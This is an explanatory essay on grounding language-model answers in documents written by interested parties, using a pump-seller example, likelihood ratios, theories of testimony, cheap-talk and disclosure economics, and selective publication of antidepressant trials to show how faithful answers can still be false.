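# Grounding a language model's answers in documents written by interested parties

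## What does it mean to ground an answer in documents?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to answer questions about medicine, law, products and politics. Grounding means basing a model's answer on identifiable documents that a reader can look up. Google Cloud's *Grounding API*, a documentation page for developers, defines it as "the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information".

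Many documents have authors with something to gain. Companies write their own product pages, litigants write their own briefs, and governments run news agencies. Suppose a buyer considering a used industrial pump gets its inspection records from the seller, gives them to a model, and asks whether the pump is sound. The model now has evidence to work from, but all of it comes from the person who wants the sale.

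### Answering from memory and answering from documents

Without documents, a model answers from its parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the drawbacks. A model's knowledge ends when its training does, and can be incomplete, wrong or out of date. The model sometimes invents answers, and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct one. Its training also didn't include private files. A model answering from its parameters therefore doesn't know how this particular pump did at its last inspection, and can only give generalities about pumps of that make and age or make something up.

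The remedy is to put relevant documents in the model's context, which is the text it has before it when it answers. A buyer can paste in four pages of records, but searching a thousand pages or the whole web requires a system that picks out the right passages. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does this by fetching documents relevant to a question and adding them to the context before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. It describes a system that joined a model's parameters to a searchable index of Wikipedia and wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model that worked from its parameters alone.

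Before anyone asks a question, a program turns the source files into plain text, cuts the text into passages and builds an index of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing each passage in two forms. One supports matching by exact words, which is good for serial numbers. The other is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, which lets the program match a question about "wear" to a passage about "deterioration". The same text advises storing dates and authorship with each passage.

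When the buyer asks a question, the system compares it with the index and retrieves candidate passages. A reranker, a slower and more precise program, then puts them in order, and the best go into the context. Both steps typically score relevance, meaning how well a passage fits the question. If the buyer asks whether this pump is sound, hardly any passage fits better than the seller's own inspection record, and it would fit just as well if the seller had made it up. If the designer gives the model only the text of a passage, the author's name stays in the index and the model has nothing from which to infer a motive.

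The model then writes its answer and attaches citations. In newer "agentic" systems, the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. But in the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the model doesn't choose which documents are in the collection, because someone assembled it beforehand, as the seller did in the pump case.

A model can settle on an answer from memory and then cite whatever passage looks close enough, so a citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their experiment, the model had not actually relied on the cited document for up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and got a lower figure, roughly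 one citation in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia. They also tested a model and three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalized at about the same rate as the original model, and one did slightly worse. To find out whether a passage mattered, an experimenter has to remove it, or swap in a contradictory one, and see whether the answer changes.

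### A faithful answer can be false

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the model actually relied on the source. In the more common sense, an answer only has to agree with the supplied documents to be faithful, whether or not they are true. Whether the answer is faithful to the documents, whether the documents are true, and whether the answer is true are therefore three separate questions.

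Suppose the seller's latest inspection report states that bearing vibration is within limits, the shaft seal does not leak, and the pump is in sound working order. The model answers that the pump is sound, mentions the vibration and the seal, and cites the report for all of it. But suppose the bearings are badly worn, and the technician copied last year's vibration reading without measuring anything. The answer matches the report on every point but is wrong about the pump.

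The software did not malfunction. A faithful answer follows from its document, so its claims about the pump are guaranteed to be true only if the document is true. The 2024 survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect retrieved context.

An answer can also be correct without support from the documents. A model that ignored the seller's report and guessed "worn bearings" from the pump's age would be right but unfaithful. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, checked model-written sentences against the retrieved documents and related passages from the models' training text. Even for the largest model in the study, about a quarter of the output that contained correct answers had no support in either source, though Stolfo acknowledges that imperfect searching of the training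 text may explain some of this.

People use the word "hallucination" for both unsupported and untrue statements, which hides the difference between them. Google Cloud says that grounding reduces hallucinations, which it describes as content that "isn't factual". Stolfo defines a hallucination as text without support in the data that the model received, in training or afterwards. The pump answer is a hallucination by Google's definition but not by Stolfo's. Grounding reduces unsupported statements fairly directly, but it reduces untrue ones only to the extent that the documents are accurate.

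*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) reports a real case from preliminary experiments, in which a popular chatbot with web search denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. This is an anecdote about one system in 2024, so we can't tell from it how often this happens, but it does show that a government's account of its own side's conduct can end up in a chatbot's reply.

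### What a faithfulness metric checks

Developers need to know whether their systems stick to the documents, and checking by hand is slow. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed an automatic score that needs no correct answer to compare against. A language model first breaks the answer into short statements. It then goes through these and decides, for each, whether the statement can be inferred from the context. The score is

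F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| is the number that the context supports.

The pump answer contains three statements (the pump is sound, vibration is within limits, the seal does not leak). The report supports all three, so F = 3/3 = 1, a perfect score. The calculation uses only the answer and the report, not the actual state of the bearings. If the seller had sent an honest report in the same words about a healthy pump, the score would be the same. A more capable judge would not change this, because it would still be comparing the same two texts.

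The metric can even penalize caution. If the model adds a fourth statement, "The seller wrote this report and gains if you believe it," the score falls to 3/4 unless the report itself contains that information. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints a recent and stricter set of instructions for a judge of summaries. The judge must fail any sentence that introduces information absent from the source, and must fail a sentence when in doubt. That rule is sensible for summaries, but if it were applied to an answer to the buyer's question, it would fail the warning the buyer most needs.

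Es and colleagues tested their score on 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction in its context and once without, and human annotators picked the more faithful answer. The score agreed with them 95% of the time. This was an easy test, because the events happened after the model's training and it had little information about them without the page. More importantly for this report, the pages came from Wikipedia, so Es and colleagues had no reason to check whether the context was true. The method remains in use, and *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the programming language R, offers four Ragas-type metrics, including faithfulness.

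Some researchers explicitly set aside whether the source is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a statement s as attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". They avoid judging whether s is factual, leave the quality of the source to other measures, and note that a working system may select its sources for trustworthiness. "According to the seller's report, the pump is sound" passes this test and is true even if the pump is faulty. Without "According to the seller's report", the sentence claims that the pump is sound, which may be false. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CaLM*, a method for checking cited answers, define the task as one where the model receives a question and a collection of "trustworthy text passages". This assumes that somebody has vetted the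 passages, but nobody has vetted the seller's report.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, makes a similar choice. It scores models separately on memory, on web search and on sticking to a supplied document. These are different skills: Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the document test and 30.6% on memory, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and 76.4%. In the document test, models must use only the document, and the designers told the people writing the tasks to avoid any that require interpreting the author's intent. This isolates one ability, so a high score doesn't show how a model would treat the seller.

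The assumption that documents are honest lasted so long partly because it did little harm in the settings researchers studied. According to Tang and colleagues, the most common tests of RAG use Wikipedia as the source. Yet the same review's examples of what RAG is for are a client's files, yesterday's news and a product catalogue, which is a seller's document. Schlichtkrull summarised the field in 2024 by writing that retrieval-augmented models are "not typically expected to distrust retrieved documents".

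### Interested parties and how they mislead

An interested party is an author who gains if the reader believes a particular answer. Fact-checkers use a similar idea. According to Schlichtkrull, members of the International Fact-Checking Network must disclose a source's relevant interests wherever a reader might reasonably conclude that those interests could affect the accuracy of the evidence. Ownership and funding are the usual signs of such interests.

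Whether an author is an interested party depends on the question. The pump's seller is an interested party on whether the pump is sound, but has little reason to misstate which way the shaft turns. An interested party isn't necessarily lying, either. A seller with an excellent pump wants the buyer to believe it is sound just as much as a seller with a bad one does, and the two may hand over reports that read the same, so it takes some thought to work out how strong such a statement is as evidence.

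Interested authors can mislead in several ways. The most direct is to state something false, such as a vibration reading that nobody took. Another is selective disclosure, which means showing true records that favour one answer and withholding those that do not. A seller who passes on the good inspections and keeps back the bad ones can mislead a buyer without including a false sentence in the file. *Skeptik* (2025), which presents a tool for news readers, cites earlier research that found such cherry-picking to be a common mechanism of media bias, along with false balance, which presents unequal positions as if they were equally well supported.

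Slanted wording changes how facts sound without changing the facts themselves. A leak becomes "minor seepage", and a machine repaired after a breakdown becomes "recently serviced". A model that faithfully summarizes a report written this way will tend to repeat the slanted wording in its answer.

When the same passing result appears in the inspection report, the sales sheet and the online advertisement, one claim can look like three. People are prone to the illusory truth effect, which *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes as taking a claim for true because it is easy to process or has come up several times. In a RAG system, repetition also takes up space in the context, regardless of how the model treats the claim. If ten passages fit and five restate one claim, only five places are left for anything else.

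Disguised authorship hides the author's interest. The report may carry the letterhead of an inspection firm that sounds independent but belongs to the seller. Careful readers would discount the rest of the report if they knew this, so hiding it makes each of the other methods more effective.

All of these are forms of testimony, which can mislead a model even if it treats the document purely as information. A hidden instruction, by contrast, is text planted in a document to make the model follow a command that its user never gave. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It is a separate problem with separate defences, and a model that ignored every hidden instruction could still believe the seller's claims about the bearings.

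Before reading the seller's records, the model can describe only how pumps of this type usually hold up. After reading them, it gives a definite answer with citations, which the buyer will probably trust more. When do such records bring the answer closer to the truth about the pump, rather than only closer to what the seller wants the buyer to think?

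## What is a statement worth when its author gains from being believed?

The seller's records make the answer more accurate only if the seller would have written something different about a faulty pump, because a report that would be the same either way gives the buyer no information about the bearings. A short calculation shows how much a motive to mislead weakens a statement as evidence.

### How far a report should change a belief

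A prior is the probability that a reader gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.5 is 1 to 1 and a probability of 0.9 is 9 to 1:

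posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose half of all used pumps of this type are sound, so the buyer's prior is 0.5. (The figures in this example are invented.) An inspector with no stake in the sale reports "sound" for 95% of sound pumps and, because some faults are hard to find, for 10% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, so the posterior after a report of "sound" is 0.90.

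The seller reports "sound" for 98% of sound pumps and 90% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is now 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so reading the full inspection report raises the buyer's probability that the pump is sound only from 0.50 to 0.52.

Out of 1,000 pumps, 500 are sound and 500 are faulty. The seller calls 490 of the sound ones and 450 of the faulty ones sound, so 48% of the seller's 940 favourable reports are wrong. A buyer who read these reports as if the neutral inspector had written them would still be 90% confident in each one.

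The seller's interest weakens the statement as evidence but doesn't reverse it. If the seller is even slightly more likely to praise a sound pump than a faulty one, the ratio is above 1 and the praise counts a little in the pump's favour. It is therefore also a mistake to conclude that the pump must be bad because the seller recommends it. That conclusion would require a ratio below 1, meaning that the seller is more likely to praise a faulty pump than a sound one. Such sellers may exist, but a reader would need separate evidence that this seller is one of them.

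The prior matters as well. If 90% of pumps of this type were sound, the seller's report would raise the probability that this one is sound from 90% to 91%. A model could then reasonably answer that the pump is very probably sound. But citing the seller's report as the reason would mislead the buyer about the source of that confidence, which is almost entirely the 90% base rate.

### Statements against interest

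A statement against interest is one that harms its author if the reader believes it. The seller in the example admits a fault in 10% of faulty pumps and mistakenly reports a fault in 2% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of a fault is 0.10/0.02 = 5, so an admission raises the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.83. That is a change of 33 points, compared with two points when the same seller says the pump is sound.

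Discounting everything a seller writes by a fixed amount would therefore be a poor rule, because the discount should apply only to statements the seller would have made whether or not they were true. But admissions are rare. This seller makes one for only 60 of the 1,000 pumps, so most buyers will never see an informative report.

An admission can be weaker evidence than a neutral finding. When the neutral inspector reports a fault, the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the probability of a fault is 0.95. The seller's admission is weaker because he reports few of the real faults and occasionally reports one that isn't there. If he reported a fault in 5% of sound pumps instead of 2%, the ratio would drop to 2 and the probability to 0.67. To match the inspector, he would have to report a fault in no more than about one sound pump in 180.

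The author also has to lose something by making the statement. A dealer who reconditions pumps for a fee gains when a buyer believes the bearings are worn. A seller who concedes that the casing is scratched loses very little, and may gain overall if the buyer takes this candor as a sign that the seller is also right about the bearings. The concession is good evidence about the casing but almost no evidence about the rest of the machine.

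### When the reader doesn't know who wrote the report

Some retrieval systems pass the model a passage without its author's name. Suppose the report is equally likely to come from the neutral inspector or the seller. On average, the two report "sound" for 96.5% of sound pumps and 50% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.93, and the posterior probability that the pump is sound is 0.66.

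This is lower than 0.71, the midpoint between 0.90 and 0.52, because sellers write "sound" far more often than inspectors do. Reading "sound" in a report therefore raises the probability that the seller wrote it from 0.50 to 0.64.

| Author | Reports "sound" if the pump is sound | Reports "sound" if it is faulty | Likelihood ratio of "sound" | Probability sound after "sound" | Probability faulty after "faulty" |
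|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral inspector | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seller | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.965 | 0.50 | 1.93 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The same wording could appear in a report from any of the three rows. A reader who learns the author's name should revise their estimate from 0.66 to either 0.90 or 0.52, so a system that drops the name loses more information than the seller's whole report contains. The name matters much less when the report is unfavourable, because a fault is likely whoever reported it.

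### Knowing the truth and wanting to tell it

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people guard against misinformation from others, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set two conditions for a reliable informant. She must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this particular audience. They give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell, although she knows just as much about prints in both cases.

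"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) treats other people's motives as a larger problem than their competence. Other people are mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things we don't, so relying on their competence usually helps us. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and sometimes they benefit most from misleading us.

The seller's row in the table could come from an honest amateur who misses nine faults in ten, or from a skilled engineer who finds nearly every fault and keeps quiet about most of them. Both report "sound" for 90% of faulty pumps, so that report is equally weak evidence from either. Better instruments would make the amateur's reports more informative but not the engineer's, because he already knows about the faults.

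Credentials are mostly a sign of competence, so a reader who relies on them can easily misjudge a source that gains from being believed. A manufacturer's engineers know more about its pumps than anyone else does, but they are interested parties on whether a design defect caused an accident. A safety regulator may be the best available authority on which pumps are dangerous and still be an interested party on whether it approved one of them too quickly. A defence ministry knows where its troops were, but it has a strong reason to describe what they did there favourably.

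Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting trust to the topic, audience and circumstances takes effort, and that people often rely on a general impression instead. They cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, so people form such impressions almost at once and on very little evidence.

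Motives also change with the situation. As Sperber and colleagues point out, misleading people you deal with repeatedly can damage your reputation and lose you more than you gain. Suppose a seller who depends on repeat customers calls only half of his faulty pumps sound. When he calls a pump sound, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.96 and raises the buyer's probability that the pump is sound to 0.66. That is far from proof, but it is much stronger evidence than the word of a seller the buyer will never meet again.

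### Should a reader trust by default?

Readers seldom know percentages like these. Philosophers have long argued over what entitles someone to believe a speaker whose record they haven't checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves be based on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a defeater, a reason to think the statement is false or unlikely to be true.

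The best-known reductionist is the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and O'Brien (2020) confirms in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* that he is usually read this way. Hume argues in *Of Miracles* that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. He says experience also teaches us when to be suspicious, such as when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, or "have an interest in what they affirm".

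Hume's advice on reports of miracles resembles the pump calculation. When someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the person "should either deceive or be deceived". He accepts the report only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. His phrase covers bad motives as well as honest error, and the comparison accounts for how unlikely the event was before anyone reported it.

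Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, took the opposite view. As Sperber and colleagues summarise him, God gave people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe others, which they are entitled to rely on. Tony Coady, a modern defender of Reid's side, argued that Hume's programme can't be carried out. To check that Alice is truthful I may need Bill's word, and to check Bill I need Carly's, so I either go round in a circle or never finish. Nobody has time to verify most of history or medicine personally, or even, as the *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* points out, their own date of birth.

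According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady also argued that a public language could not exist unless testimony were reliable, because words could not have kept shared meanings if people had mostly used them to say false things. This argument may well show that testimony is reliable on the whole. But it gives little support to sellers' reports about their own pumps, since those could all be false and English words would still keep their shared meanings.

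Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a narrower version of Hume's position. She agrees with Coady that nobody can establish from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, since children learn language and much else by trusting adults. But she thinks nobody needs to, because it is enough that a hearer can sometimes find independent evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement. By trustworthy, she means that the speaker is sincere and that the statement would be true if the speaker sincerely asserted it. These two conditions are close to those in Sperber and colleagues.

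Fricker holds that a hearer may start by assuming that a speaker is sincere and, on everyday matters such as what the speaker had for breakfast, competent. But the hearer must keep paying attention. The hearer's main task is to work out why the speaker made this assertion on this occasion, and the explanation will usually settle whether to believe it. Fricker ranks this above relying on a record of past accuracy. If a seller described a hundred shafts correctly when he had no reason to misdescribe them, that record is a poor guide to what he will write about worn bearings, where he does have a reason.

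There is also some experimental evidence on whether people trust by default, which is separate from whether they should. Daniel Gilbert's group showed people sentences giving made-up meanings for Hopi words, each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had believed first and checked afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had reason to care about these sentences. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

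Sperber and colleagues raise a further difficulty for default trust. People who examine a statement only when the circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still pay them a little attention.

### A reader that cannot leave its context

A person who doubts the seller can call another customer or go and look at the pump, but a language model without search or other tools has only its context and what it learned in training. The two philosophical positions have different consequences for such a model.

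Under Fricker's approach, a model that knows the seller wrote the report should clearly be careful, because the seller's interest in the sale explains the word "sound" whether or not the pump is sound. The default-trust view is harder to apply. On a strict reading, a defeater has to indicate that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. The seller's interest does neither, since the pump is still sound with probability 0.52, but it removes most of the support that the statement would otherwise give. Fricker notes that in some versions of the default view, only strong evidence of untrustworthiness cancels the right to believe a speaker, while in weaker versions, anything that raises a question about the speaker does. Only the weaker versions would stop a model from taking the seller's word.

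The camps disagree about a passage with no named author. Critics of default trust often cite an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, whom the reader has no reason to doubt and no reason to believe. A retrieved passage without a name is in much the same position. Default trust permits the model to believe it, while the reductionist rule forbids this. The calculation gives an intermediate result. Under the assumptions above, the passage raises the probability to 0.66, which justifies leaning towards "sound" but not stating it as a fact.

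Default trust has another weakness when the reader can't check other sources. Reid allowed that experience of deceit limits people's readiness to believe, and most people meet deceit at some point. But if the seller chose every page in the model's context, he also chose which reasons for doubt appear there. The absence of warning signs is then much weaker evidence that the pages are reliable than it would be in a conversation that other people could join.

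The reductionist rule has the opposite problem. It requires reasons that don't rest on testimony, and nearly everything a language model has learned about pumps or sellers comes from what people wrote. Applied literally, the rule would prevent the model from believing any document. Critics similarly object that three-year-olds seem justified in believing their parents, even though they haven't lived long enough to check their parents' reliability. A more workable version would ask for reasons that don't come from this seller. The model's ample general knowledge of how sellers behave would then count. According to the encyclopedia, several philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, have used probability calculations to show how a hearer could gain positive reasons of this kind.

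Fricker thinks that a speaker's manner very often reveals insincerity, and that hearers pick up the signs without knowing how. A written report has no tone of voice, so its readers lose some of what she relies on. This loss may matter less than it seems, because Sperber and colleagues review research in which even trained people did badly at detecting lies from non-verbal behaviour. Readers can still check for several of Hume's warning signs, including contradictions, overinsistent claims and, if the document names its author, the author's interest.

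The buyer asked about the pump, so a useful answer has to explain how little evidence the seller's assertion provides about it. A model could avoid the dispute by reporting only what the seller asserted, but that wouldn't answer the buyer's question.

### What free and unverifiable speech can convey

This section has so far treated the seller's habits as fixed numbers, but in practice they depend partly on the reader. Sperber and colleagues suggest that most communication is honest at least partly because vigilant audiences leave few situations in which dishonesty benefits the speaker. If buyers stopped being vigilant, a seller would have more to gain from calling faulty pumps sound, and the claim that a pump is sound would be worth even less.

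Economists study this with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't verify. The founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), models a sender with private information and a receiver whose action affects them both. The receiver understands the sender's incentives and allows for them. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender always divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

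A simple version of the model shows why the ranges appear. The pump's condition is a number from 0 (scrap) to 1 (as new), with every value equally likely. The buyer decides how hard to run the pump, and the best workload for the buyer equals the pump's condition. The seller makes money on spare parts, so he wants the buyer to exceed that workload by b = 0.1. He also pays for repairs under warranty, so he doesn't want the buyer to run it any harder than that. Each of them loses more the further the workload is from the one they prefer.

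Exact ratings can't work here. If the buyer believed them, a seller whose pump was at 0.5 would write 0.6. A buyer who understood this would subtract 0.1, and the seller would then want to add more. But two broad labels can work. Suppose the seller writes "poor" for pumps below some boundary a and "good" for pumps above it. The buyer sets the workload at the middle of the range, which is a/2 for "poor" and (1 + a)/2 for "good". At the boundary, the seller must be indifferent between the labels, so the workload he wants, a + b, has to lie halfway between those two:

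a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3, and the two workloads are 0.15 and 0.65. A seller whose pump is at 0.2 would like a workload of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he writes "poor" out of self-interest. The buyer therefore gets true but limited information from an interested party.

If b falls to 0.05, three labels become possible. If it rises to 0.25, the boundary reaches zero, so the seller writes "good" about every pump and the message carries no information, an outcome economists call babbling. Crawford and Sobel show more generally, under some further assumptions, that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

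"Poor" covers less than a third of the scale and "good" covers the rest, so the seller's bad news is more precise than his good news. This also hurts a seller whose pump is at 0.95, because he can't believably distinguish it from one at 0.4. Crawford and Sobel find that before the sender learns the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges.

Most people selling a used pump want the highest price they can get, whatever its condition. Buyers therefore can't learn a pump's condition from its label, because sellers would put any wording that raised the price on every pump. In the earlier calculation, this would mean a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The ratio there was 1.09, and the small difference must come from something outside the model, such as the seller's conscience or fear of getting caught.

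These results depend on the receiver knowing what the sender wants. A reader who took ratings at face value would fare worse, because the seller would write 0.6 for a pump at 0.5 and be believed. So a language model that doesn't consider the author's motive can't count on even the rough information that cheap talk allows.

Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misreporting carries a penalty in some of them. A real seller can also offer a warranty, for example, and he pays if the pump fails. If he offers one on 90% of sound pumps and 30% of faulty ones, the offer has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the buyer's probability that the pump is sound from 0.5 to 0.75, much more than his word alone did.

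*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie. A signed vibration log with a legal penalty for falsifying it comes close to this. The penalty discourages the seller from inventing readings but gives them no reason to disclose bad ones.

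## How can records mislead when every sentence in them is true?

Suppose the penalty for falsifying records works perfectly, so every page in the seller's file is genuine. The file can still badly mislead the buyer, because its contents depend on the seller's choices as well as on the pump.

### Five passes out of how many?

Suppose a sound pump passes a pressure test with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.5, independently each time. The seller runs the test 20 times and gives the buyer five reports, all passes.

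A buyer who thinks the seller ran only five tests will raise their probability that the pump is sound from 0.5 to 0.95. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so five passes together have a ratio of 1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9.

Now suppose the buyer knows that the seller ran 20 tests and hands over five passes whenever he has at least that many. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often each kind of pump passes at least five of the 20 tests. A sound pump practically always does. A faulty pump averages ten passes and gets at least five 99.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.994 ≈ 1.006, so the probability that the pump is sound stays at 0.50.

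| Tests the seller ran | Chance of at least five passes, sound pump | Chance of at least five passes, faulty pump | Likelihood ratio | Probability sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 18.9 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 8.1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.006 | 0.50 |

The buyer holds the same five pages in every row. One extra test that he doesn't know about more than halves their value. If he thinks five tests and 20 tests are equally likely, the ratio is 1.55 and the probability is 0.61.

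The 15 missing reports would have nearly settled whether the pump is sound. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a typical full record for a sound pump, with 18 passes and two failures, favours "sound" by about 1,570 to 1. A typical record for a faulty pump, with ten of each, favours "faulty" by about 27,000 to 1. By choosing five pages, the seller makes strong evidence almost uninformative without changing any figures. A model that reports "five tests, five passes" would still get a perfect faithfulness score.

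### When silence is bad news

A suspicious buyer might ask why the seller stopped at five. A seller with 18 passes would want to show all 18, so if the buyer knows about the 20 tests, he can treat every missing report as a failure. This puts pressure on the seller to show everything he has, a process economists call unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) found that in equilibrium, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds about his product to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument that year.

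Suppose every pump seller has a certificate stating the pump's condition on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Sellers can show their certificates or withhold them, but can't forge them, and buyers pay according to the condition they expect. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would assume an average condition of 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would gain by showing one. The remaining sellers would then all have pumps below 0.5, so buyers would lower their estimate to 0.25, and sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would gain by showing theirs too. The estimate keeps halving until only a seller with a worthless pump has no reason to disclose, so buyers learn the condition of every pump even though no law requires disclosure.

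Buyers can infer low quality from a seller's silence only if they know that a certificate exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a pump seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He tells buyers when he knows the quality is high and stays silent when he knows it is low. Buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has nothing to report, so he can sell a bad pump for more than it is worth.

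The certificate example shows how much concealment this allows. Let a fraction q of sellers have no certificate and no way of proving it. The others stay silent if their pump's condition is below some threshold t, and t must equal the condition that buyers expect from a silent seller. Solving for t gives

t = √q / (1 + √q)

If a quarter of sellers have no certificate, t is one third. Out of 1,200 sellers, 300 have no certificate and another 300 are hiding a bad result. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they treat a pump at 0.05 as if it were at 0.33. Even if only one seller in a hundred lacks a certificate, sellers with results below 0.09 can still hide them.

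A language model reading the seller's file is usually in a worse position than these buyers. A retrieval system indexes only the documents it is given, so it has no entry for the 15 reports the seller withheld. The model can infer a gap only if it has some idea of what the file should contain, for example from a maintenance schedule that requires monthly tests or from report numbers that jump from 3 to 11. When it finds a gap, it also has to lower its estimate. If it treated missing certificates as average, every seller below 0.5 would gain by withholding theirs.

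### Choosing the test instead of the results

Even if a new law forced the seller to hand over every result, he could still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this choice can help, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The law requires him to report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

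Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent, so it incriminates 300 of each. Each of those 600 is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts them all. If the investigation incriminated any more innocent people, innocence would be more likely than guilt and she would stop convicting.

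The conviction rate has doubled from 30% to 60%, and half of the convictions are wrong. The prosecutor hid nothing, and the judge knew how he designed the investigation and reasoned correctly from the result. She decides 700 of the 1,000 cases correctly, the same number she would have gotten right by acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence.

A pump seller can do the same. Suppose half of all pumps are sound, and the buyer will pay only if the probability that this one is sound is at least 0.75. The seller picks a test that passes every sound pump and a third of the faulty ones. A pass then raises the probability to exactly 0.75, and two thirds of the pumps sell, compared with half under a perfect test. Real sellers have less freedom, because a test with exactly the right leniency may not exist. But the example shows that a buyer with a complete set of records still needs to know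 what the test can detect.

### Antidepressant trials in journals and in the regulator's files

Researchers can rarely measure selective disclosure, because they don't have the missing records. Drug trials are an exception, because a company seeking US approval for a new drug must report its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the ones that failed. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about them.

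| FDA's judgement | Trials | In journals as positive | In journals as not positive | Not in journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen positive results in 94% of them, while the FDA judged 51% of the full set of 74 trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

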